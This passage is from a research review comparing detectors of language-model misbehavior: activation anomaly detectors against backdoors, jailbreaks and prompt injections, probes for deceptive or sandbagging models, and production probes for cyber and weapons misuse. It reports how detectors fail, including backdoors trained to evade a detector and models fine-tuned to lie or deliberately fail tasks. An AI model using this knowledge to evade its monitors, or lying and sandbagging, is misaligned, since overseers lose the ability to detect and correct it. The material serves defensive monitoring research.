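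The scores on individual questions are consistent with this. For Llama, Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.750 on questions where both characters would give the same answer and 0.712 where they would differ. LOF scored 0.763 and 0.768. The detectors seem to respond to which character the model is answering for, whether or not the faulty rule leads to an error. Under Christiano's proposal, a detector should do this if the model really reasons differently for Bob, but an unfamiliar group of names could produce the same pattern.

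In some datasets, the mix of "true" and "false" answers also differed between easy and hard questions. In the science dataset, over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false". Normal test prompts then look anomalous because the model answers "false", which may explain why several detectors scored below 0.5. The population dataset had a similar imbalance, but this cannot fully explain the failure on Llama's activations there, since LOF scored 0.987 on Mistral's activations for the same questions.

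Some quirks were also weak. To measure this, the researchers gave a model the same question with each kind of name and compared how well it predicted each character's answers. Low detection scores on Llama generally went with small differences in behavior. Sentiment was an exception, since most detectors did badly even though the models behaved very differently for the two characters.

The distance between the Alice and Bob activations was a better guide to how well detectors worked. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. At 0.01, the averages are a tenth as far apart as a typical prompt is from the overall mean. A classifier trained with labels might still find such a difference if it lay in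 a direction with little other variation, but a detector that adds up deviations in every direction easily misses it.

### One score for all layers

Two papers from 2026 report much broader success. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses one method, LCF, against backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that the user asks the model to process, such as an email.

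LCF applies Mahalanobis distance twice. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts each layer's activations from those of the next layer to get a vector δ. It then computes

s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each dimension over 200 normal examples. This ignores correlations between dimensions, which 200 examples could not estimate reliably when there are thousands of dimensions. Like kNN, s responds more to a small change in every dimension than to a large change in one. There is one s per layer, or between 28 and 48 numbers for the models tested. A second Mahalanobis distance, which does take correlations into account, combines these into a single score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system declines to answer.

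Min and colleagues tested seven kinds of backdoor trigger, each in models trained to respond with either negative sentiment or a refusal. The jailbreaks included DAN, a template for telling the model to play an AI without rules, and GCG, which adds an optimized string of gibberish. The table shows the results by attack, with AUROCs in the first four rows.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
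|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN template | 0.927 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| GCG gibberish | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Softer role-play | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.979 |
| Harmful request alone | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| Text injections detected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code injections detected in programming questions | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Backdoor attacks that still succeed | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

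These are good results for a method developed without examples of attacks, although it also blocked about 12% to 22% of normal prompts instead of the intended 10%. The backdoor averages include two models that the paper leaves out of its headline figures. Both often produced the attacker's output without the trigger, and about 77% of attacks on them got past the detector. A detector fitted to a model's normal behavior has little basis for flagging misbehavior that is already part of it.

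In its backdoor tests, the paper compares LCF with five other defenses, such as retraining the model, pruning its weights or comparing its output with that of a clean model. It does not compare LCF with LOF or kNN on the same activations, so the tests do not show that LCF is the best anomaly detector.

It does compare LCF with Mahalanobis distance at a single layer, the third from last, and each method beats the other by a large margin in some cases. The table gives the share of backdoor attacks that still succeed in four cases where the attacker trained the model to refuse.

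| Model and trigger | Single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BadNet | 1.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CTBA | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Sleeper | 41.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, VPI | 70.0% | 0.0% |

In the first two cases the single layer also gave fewer false alarms, so its advantage does not come from a stricter threshold. It gave fewer in the last two as well, which accounts for some of its misses. Averaged over all 14 backdoors, the single layer was slightly better on Gemma and far worse on Qwen2.5 7B. The most informative layer varied from the 3rd to the 45th. Jailbreaks tended to stand out in early layers, prompt injections in middle ones and backdoors in later ones. Using all the layers avoids having to guess which is best, but dilutes a signal that appears in only a few.

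The tasks favor a detector of unusual inputs because a DAN template or a string of gibberish looks nothing like the ordinary instructions in the calibration data. Harmful requests without such framing are much harder to detect on the smaller models. The activations still contain enough information to detect them, since a supervised detector trained on labeled attacks scored at least 0.98 on those requests for all four models. Similarly, LCF caught every code injection in emails, where code is out of place, but missed more than half of those in programming questions on Llama.

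Min and colleagues found that prompt length did not explain the injection results. They did not test harmless prompts written as gibberish or role-play, so it is unclear whether LCF responds to the attack or to its style. They also report that calibration on general instructions does not transfer to email or programming questions, so the normal data must come from the same setting as the test data.

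An attacker who knows about LCF can make it less effective. The researchers trained backdoors into Llama with a penalty for high LCF scores. With a moderate penalty, up to 15.5% of the attacks succeeded against LCF, compared with 35% to 98.5% against its single-layer version. With a stronger penalty, one of the three triggers succeeded against LCF 76.5% of the time. The backdoor results in the table therefore apply to attackers who were not trying to avoid detection.

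### Clusters of normal activations

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compare detectors more directly in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. Distances become less informative as dimensions increase, so they propose a solution that relies on local sparsity, meaning that similar inputs activate mostly the same few SAE features.

Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, converts activations into SAE features, typically 16,384 of them, with about 100 active at once. It groups the normal examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. It then scores a new response by its distance from the nearest cluster center, measured on those features. A second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster and slightly adjusts the SAE to fit it. It scores a response by the reconstruction error.

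The researchers fitted the detectors to about 206,000 safe examples and tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. They used activations from one layer, at the end of the model's response. Each AUROC in the table is an average over the three categories of harm.

| Detector | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
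| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.794 | 1.83 |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.762 | 2.67 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.780 | 2.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.756 | 3.42 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.829 | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.886 | 0.756 | 4.42 |
| CVDD | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.672 | 0.545 | 6.00 |
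| Deep SVDD | 0.389 | 0.475 | 0.389 | 0.535 | 0.665 | 0.507 | 7.00 |

The two new methods each come first on two of the six models. With seven detectors and six models, the Nemenyi test requires average ranks to differ by about 3.7 places, so the top five detectors are statistically tied. The top four have mean AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.89. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single method dominates on the five larger models.

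Some rankings reverse between models. The Gaussian mixture scores 0.08 higher than Mahalanobis distance on GPT-oss but 0.04 lower on Gemma. The paper's main results average over the three kinds of harm, so they cannot show whether rankings also reverse between kinds of harm on the same model. Such reversals would matter more to someone monitoring only one model.

The ranking also depends on the measure. When the threshold allows 5% false alarms, the one-class support vector machine detects 69% of harmful examples on Ministral, the highest rate among these detectors, although it ranks fifth there by AUROC. On Llama, the best of these detectors catches only 46%, compared with 91% for a linear probe trained on labeled harmful examples.

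The evidence that local sparsity explains the results is mixed. Keeping only the most active features raises FreqMask-KM's AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss and 0.09 on Gemma, but makes almost no difference on Llama or Qwen3. FreqMask-KM uses the same features for every cluster and averaged 0.904 on the five larger models. A more local version, which selects features separately for each cluster, averaged 0.790. Mahalanobis distance, which uses no sparse features, averaged 0.893.

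A further test shows how much these scores depend on familiar normal data. The safe examples used for fitting included the safe portions of the test benchmarks, so the normal test data came from known sources. When the researchers added two kinds of harmless text that the detectors had not seen, sentence-completion questions and requests for help, FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rate normal inputs in this mix as more anomalous than harmful ones.

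The researchers corrected this with labels. Harmful inputs and unfamiliar harmless ones tended to fall in different clusters, so the researchers rescaled the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, about the same as a supervised classifier's. On Llama, 1% of the harmful data is at least 600 examples, and the labeled harmless examples came from the same two sources as the harmless texts in the test.

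## Probes trained on examples of deception and misuse

A probe learns from labeled examples of misbehavior, so its user has to choose those examples instead of guessing how the anomalies are distributed. This is difficult for deception, because nobody has a collection of confirmed lies by a highly capable model trying to hide its own goals. Researchers usually instruct a model to lie, train a probe on its activations and test whether the probe also detects other lies.

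### Training on paired instructions

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a deception probe that several later studies have reused. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers feed the model a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, twice, as though the model had said it. The first time, a system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. The second time, "deceptive" replaces "honest". The researchers then save the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five, so the saved part usually ends before it is clear whether the statement is true.

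The words of the statement are the same under the honest and deceptive prompts, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. Logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b that make w·x + b high for activations x under the deceptive prompt and low for those under the honest one. The score of a new response is the average of w·x + b over its tokens.

The original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on an evaluation (sandbagging). Researchers later found that the probe also flags fiction and role-play, so it may partly detect anything other than plain factual statements.

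*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) identifies a separate problem with the probe's threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. The threshold should have been the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed, but the released code used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With the correct threshold, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%. This mistake does not affect comparisons that use AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

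### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each choice accounted for. The instruction pair, for example, would account for 100% if all probes with the same pair had the same AUROC, whatever their other settings. The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

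| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content, since changing the facts made so little difference. The layer's small share is less informative, because a factor's share depends on how widely the experimenters vary it, and on Gemma they tried only three of the 42 layers (20, 25 and 31).

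The AUROCs came from a validation set of 150 responses drawn from three datasets, so the large share for the instruction pair means only that some pairs produce better probes than others on this mixture. It does not show whether different pairs are best for different kinds of deception.

### Matching the probe to the deception

Natarajan and colleagues compared probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma. They based 16 instruction pairs on a published taxonomy of deception, with each pair covering one type, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. Another 34 pairs only reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

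With the original instructions, the mean AUROC over the ten datasets was 0.689. The single probe that did best on the validation set averaged 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy probe separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The table shows five of the datasets. MASK is a benchmark that pressures a model to lie.

| Dataset | Original instructions | Best taxonomy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
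| MASK, writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lying about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The pair that did best on the last dataset told the model to give the more convenient answer even if it was inaccurate. Pairs about concealment did best on sandbagging.

One case suggests why the probes give different results. The model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX, the model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the first probe responds to whether the model departs from what its role calls for, and the second to whether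 its answer is factually correct.

The figure of 0.797 overstates what a user could achieve, because the researchers picked the best probe using the same labeled responses on which they graded it. On a dataset of about 200 responses, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.036. If 16 equally good probes made independent errors of that size, the best would look about 0.06 better than it was. The real bias is probably smaller because all the probes score the same responses and many behave alike. Six of the 16, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave scores with an average correlation of 0.85. But even a smaller bias could account for part of the advantage over the best single probe, which is only 0.076.

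Two checks suggest that some of the advantage is real. In one, the researchers split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. On the dataset of lies about known facts, the same probe won in nine of ten random splits. On the dataset where the model repeats a lie when challenged, the correlation between the rankings on the two halves was only 0.20.

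The other check tested whether a user can choose the probe in advance. For each of the 16 types of deception, the researchers had Gemma produce a new set of responses, using prompts worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with the three expected by chance. Many of the probes did well on several sets, such as evasion and hoaxes, so the types evidently share much of their signal. A user who knows the type of deception can therefore expect some benefit from choosing the matching probe. However, the synthetic lies are simpler than those in most of the ten datasets, because the researchers prompted for exactly the behavior that the matching probe was trained to detect.

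Cooney and colleagues found that the more varied training data did not produce a better general-purpose probe on a test that mixes many motives for lying. Across their models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a probe flags and the share of honest responses it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 0.5. The change helped on some models and hurt on others, raising the score from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6 27B but lowering it from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5 27B.

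### One scoring rule, many training sets

Every probe here is a logistic regression on activations from the same model, and the researchers changed only the training examples, so differences in the probes' rankings largely reflect differences in their training sets. The closest parallel is the experiment in which Ding and colleagues trained one network design on five families of artificial anomalies. The tabular benchmarks, by contrast, compared detectors that learned from the same data but scored it differently.

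Better scoring rules would have added little on these ten datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations almost always contained a direction that separated lies from honest answers, but the probes trained on paired instructions had found a different one.

A near-perfect score of this kind doesn't prove that the probe has found deception. If every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to lie, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a detector gains from the activations that produced the behavior. It studied models that changed an answer to match a user's hint or followed an instruction hidden in a tool's output. It compared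 monitors trained on the original activations with monitors trained on activations that the same model computed when it reread the finished transcript, in a different format or with an added system prompt.

On the hint task, the monitors with the original activations had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98 across four models. Across both tasks, they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014, so most of what they detected could be recovered from the transcript. These monitors were more complex than linear probes because they included small fine-tuned additions to the model, but a probe could depend on the transcript in the same way. Its results would then reflect any quirks in the wording of its training examples.

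### Different kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on a wider range of lies. The models generate the lies, which vary in subject and in the reason for lying. Cooney and colleagues report that instruction-pair probes and detectors that ask the model follow-up questions both performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its datasets to compare seven kinds of probe on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained the probes on examples like those of the original study, together with 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They took activations from about a fifth or two-thirds of the way through the network. In the four test datasets, the model lies about:

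- whether it is human or has some other property, because a prompt tells it to convince the user;
- whether it knows the user's gender, which fine-tuning has taught it to keep secret;
- the answer to a multiple-choice question about biology or computer security, in a harmful context;
- whether it knows how to do something dangerous.

The table gives AUROCs for three of the probes and for an upper bound. The mass-mean probe uses the direction between the average honest and average deceptive activations. Truth2D first reduces the activations to two directions, one for truth and one for negation. The upper bound comes from a probe trained on half of the test dataset itself, using activations taken after a follow-up question.

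| Probe and depth | Own identity | User's gender | Multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, early | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Logistic, deeper | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Truth2D, early | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Truth2D, deeper | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Mass-mean, early | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Mass-mean, deeper | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
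| Upper bound, early | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Upper bound, deeper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

At the early layer, the three probe designs in the table and two others had mean AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.49 across the four datasets. The five designs averaged 0.70 on lies about identity and 0.14 on dangerous knowledge. So the designs tend to fail on the same data, much as Johnston and colleagues' anomaly detectors did. In a separate test on Gemma 2 27B, replacing the activations with sparse autoencoder features also made little difference.

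Depth matters more, but whether a deeper layer helps depends on the data. Moving the logistic probe deeper raises its score by 0.08 on lies about identity and lowers it by 0.33 on multiple-choice questions. Natarajan and colleagues compared only middle and later layers, so they would have missed an effect like this.

The probes do far worse than guessing on the dangerous-knowledge dataset, where reversing their scores would give AUROCs above 0.8. Kretschmar and colleagues had earlier found the same with another model and probe. Lies in this dataset deny having dangerous knowledge, so they may resemble ordinary refusals, while honest answers admit to having it. Reversing the scores would not fix the problem, because the reversed probes would fail on lies about identity.

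Moustafa and colleagues also varied the types of lies in the training data. With early activations, training on exaggerations worked best for lies about identity, fabrications for multiple choice, and omissions for dangerous knowledge. For the gender secret, leaving out DolusChat altogether worked best. With deeper activations, fabrications worked best for identity and omissions for multiple choice. A mixture of all three types never worked best.

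This need not conflict with the result of Ying and colleagues, whose probe worked on every kind of falsehood after training on all of them. They tested the probe on kinds of falsehood it had learned from, whereas the DolusChat mixture, though varied, contained none of the four test situations.

Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the labels in one dataset are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answers in the multiple-choice dataset for Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers conflicted with 13% of the labels on responses marked honest and 34% on those marked as lies. The source of the questions is a likely cause, since the model flagged about 30% of them as mislabeled or ambiguous. The doubtful labels may be why even the upper bound reaches only 0.75 to 0.82 on that dataset.

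### Finding directions that transfer

If the activations contain the right direction for each dataset, it may be possible to guide a probe toward a direction that works on several. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests this with Llama 3.1 8B. A logistic probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUROC of 0.706 on a dataset in which a model reports on its insider trading to a manager, 0.874 on one in which it answers a direct question about the trading, and 0.606 on one in which it sandbags.

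The researchers then kept the role-playing data for training but restricted the probe to a few principal components of the activations. They added one component at a time, always the one that most improved the AUROC on labeled examples from the target dataset. With only 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the insider trading reports and about 0.83 on sandbagging, close to that of a probe trained directly on the target data.

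These scores are better evidence than the matched-probe figure of 0.797 that the datasets share directions, because they come from examples not used in the selection. But finding those directions required labels from the target dataset. The components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set, so the training data alone did not show which components to keep.

A partial solution chose components without using target data. A language model looked at the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and judged whether the difference would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap to the best selection, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. All of these results come from one model and one training dataset.

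### Thirty-one models, and some trained to lie

Most of these studies use one or two models, so a ranking of detectors might not hold on others. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Two of the detectors are probes on activations:

- The instruction-pair probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with new weights for each model.
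- The did-you-lie probe uses a follow-up question. After a response, the user asks whether the model lied, and the probe scores the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". The training examples include lies that the model admits to and lies that it denies.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the response. It learns from how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" on each.
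- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the response and any written reasoning that precedes it.

For the main test, the researchers asked each model trivia questions that it could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They then instructed it to answer honestly or gave it one of 64 prompts that used pressure, role-play or a plain instruction to get it to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The table gives balanced accuracies for five of the models.

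| Model | Judge | Instruction pair | Did-you-lie | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The judge ranks first on most models but last on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. Those four do not write out their reasoning before answering, and a judge that sees only a wrong answer to a trivia question has little basis for telling a lie from a mistake.

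The instruction-pair probe scores higher than the did-you-lie probe on 22 of the 32 models in the full results and lower on eight. Its largest lead is 0.27, on Gemma 4 31B, while the did-you-lie probe never leads by more than 0.06. The instruction-pair probe leads on most of the more capable models and most of the less capable ones.

This order depends on the kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to behave in ways they would deny when asked, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing math questions. Similar models built earlier by other researchers might have learned to give false answers without believing them false. The new models state their real beliefs in their written reasoning, which makes it easier to verify that they are lying. The table gives medians for prompted lies and for lies told by the fine-tuned models.

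| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The did-you-lie probe goes from last to first among these three by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC on the trained liars is the same as the instruction-pair probe's. Its lead therefore comes mostly from the threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of ordinary responses would exceed it. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the written reasoning, which favors a detector that reads that reasoning.

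The ranking of the two probes reverses more clearly when the model stays the same. On Qwen3.5 27B, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.95 on the trivia lies and the did-you-lie probe scored 0.93. When a prompt, without any fine-tuning, made the same model conceal that it knew the user's gender, the instruction-pair probe fell to 0.50 and the did-you-lie probe to 0.85. The choice of threshold does not explain this gap, because the AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold, were 0.68 and at least 0.90. For these two detectors, the kind of lie affects the ranking more than the model's capability does.

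Probes can also be tested on lies that were not created for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, though the models sometimes reveal them anyway. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such topics. Prompting the censored model to classify its own answers as true or false worked nearly as well as prompting an uncensored model to classify them. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were similarly accurate and needed less computation. A general probe can evidently sometimes detect false statements even from a model trained to make them.

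### Probes in production

AI companies use probes mainly to detect users who misuse a model, for example to hack into systems. Training examples of misuse are easier to get than examples of deception, because experts can write harmful requests and label them. But the probe must work on inputs ranging from a one-line question to a codebase of a million tokens, with very few false alarms.

A probe scores every token, and probe designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores. Averaging can hide a harmful passage of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, because the passage is only about 0.01% of the tokens. Taking the highest score avoids this, but then a high score on any one token in a harmless prompt of that length can cause a false alarm.

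Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probe designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained nearly all the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on several kinds of traffic. An attention probe takes a weighted average across tokens, with weights learned from the training data. The rolling attention probe computes this average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, found another design. The table shows the percentages of harmless prompts flagged and attacks missed.

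| Detector | Long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn flagged | Multi-turn missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 8.2 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 3.3 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
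| AlphaEvolve | 1.7 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7 | 6.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Kramár and colleagues conclude that no single method dominates across these shifts. Some of the apparent reversals in ranking come from the detectors' thresholds. The linear probe with a moving average misses the fewest multi-turn attacks of the detectors in the table, but only because its threshold is low enough that it also flags three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations, which all discuss cybersecurity.

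Other differences between the probes are real. The attention probe catches nearly all the known jailbreaks but fails on long attacks, while rolling attention and AlphaEvolve's design both handle long and multi-turn traffic better than the simple linear probe. In the red-team attacks, a language model hid the request inside a story. AlphaEvolve's design misses far fewer of these attacks than rolling attention does, but more of the known jailbreaks. It also has fewer false alarms on short prompts, so a looser threshold does not explain its advantage on the stories.

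Overall, the leading designs are tied. A probe's results vary with its random starting point, so the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. In simulated repeats of this process, rolling attention beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time.

Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data made up for its weaker design. The share of long attacks it missed fell from 88% to 1.3%, and its overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, fell slightly below that of rolling attention. But training cost 22 times as much, so the researchers preferred to change the design.

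Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a simpler probe, which is linear and uses the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was nearly as robust to attacks as a separate classifier built by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance depended critically on smoothing the scores over neighboring tokens and on giving more weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores.

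*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares six probe designs on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The preferred probe, ICP, is a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at each token. The paper also tests a tokenwise neural network, which scores each token separately, and an attention probe similar to designs from Google and OpenAI.

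The main test used long sessions in which a model works with tools. The researchers divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labeled each chunk separately. ICP was best at identifying the harmful chunks, catching 93.1% of them compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. The thresholds flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. The same automated process produced both ICP's training labels and the test labels, which gave ICP an advantage over a general-purpose model that knew only the written policy. The leading probes performed about equally at deciding whether a session contained any harm.

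The ranking changed on other traffic. The table shows results on isolated requests and on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The partial AUROC covers only false alarm rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5.

| Detector | Isolated requests, AUROC | Isolated requests, partial AUROC | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | 0.962 | 0.867 | 0.56% |
| Tokenwise network | 0.955 | 0.866 | 0.65% |
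| Attention | 0.956 | 0.873 | 1.62% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 0.09% |

On isolated requests, the three probes perform within the margin of error of one another, and the language models do better at low false-alarm rates. On harmless sessions, the attention probe raises almost three times as many false alarms as ICP. With a stricter threshold, the order of the probes changes again, but all three flag fewer than 0.1% of the sessions.

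ICP also worked well against attacks that had already succeeded on Beam, reducing the estimated share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers had not been trying to evade ICP.

On the main test, ICP and the tokenwise network performed about equally when trained on 10,000 labeled chunks, and ICP did better only with more. Recurrent probes were better at locating harm when trained with a label for each chunk, and better at detecting that a session contained harm when trained with one label per session.

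## Combining detectors and choosing among them

When different detectors work best on different tasks, a user can try to pick the right one or combine the scores of several. Picking is hard because comparing detectors by AUROC requires labeled anomalies, which users usually lack.

### Choosing a detector without labels

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested seven families of strategies for choosing a detector without labels. They ran eight detectors with many settings each, which gave 297 candidates. Each strategy had to pick one candidate for each of 39 datasets, using only the data and the candidates' anomaly scores.

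Three of the families evaluate each candidate alone. One splits a candidate's scores into a high group and a low group, and gives higher ratings to candidates whose groups are compact and far apart. The researchers made this split using the true number of anomalies, which a real user wouldn't know. The other four families use agreement among candidates. The simplest picks the candidate whose ranking of the points is most similar, on average, to all the others' rankings.

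| Way of choosing | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0.34 |
| Judging each candidate alone | 0.32–0.35 |
| Agreement among candidates | 0.37–0.40 |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 0.40 |

None of the strategies that judge each candidate on its own achieved significantly higher average precision (the area under the precision–recall curve) than a random pick. The strategies based on agreement among candidates did, but none significantly beat an isolation forest with random settings. Merging the candidates' scores by agreement did no better than picking one candidate. Since every strategy requires training all the candidates first, Ma and colleagues conclude that none would be useful in practice.

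Isolation forest was not an especially hard baseline to beat. It did about as well as the 84th best of the 297 candidates on each dataset, and some other detector outperformed it on 28 of the 39 datasets, but the strategies failed to identify which one. Selecting by agreement favors a typical detector, which shares any weakness common to most of the pool.

Recent work on detecting faulty machines by sound is more encouraging, and closer to the problem with activations because its detectors also use a neural network's internal features. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) compares ways of choosing among kNN detectors. A single fixed choice, based on labeled anomalies from related machines, beat random choice by 3.6 percentage points. Choosing only by how much the scores of normal sounds vary beat random choice by 2.4 points.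 The best methods tested the candidates on artificial anomalies and did better than the fixed choice without using any real anomalies.

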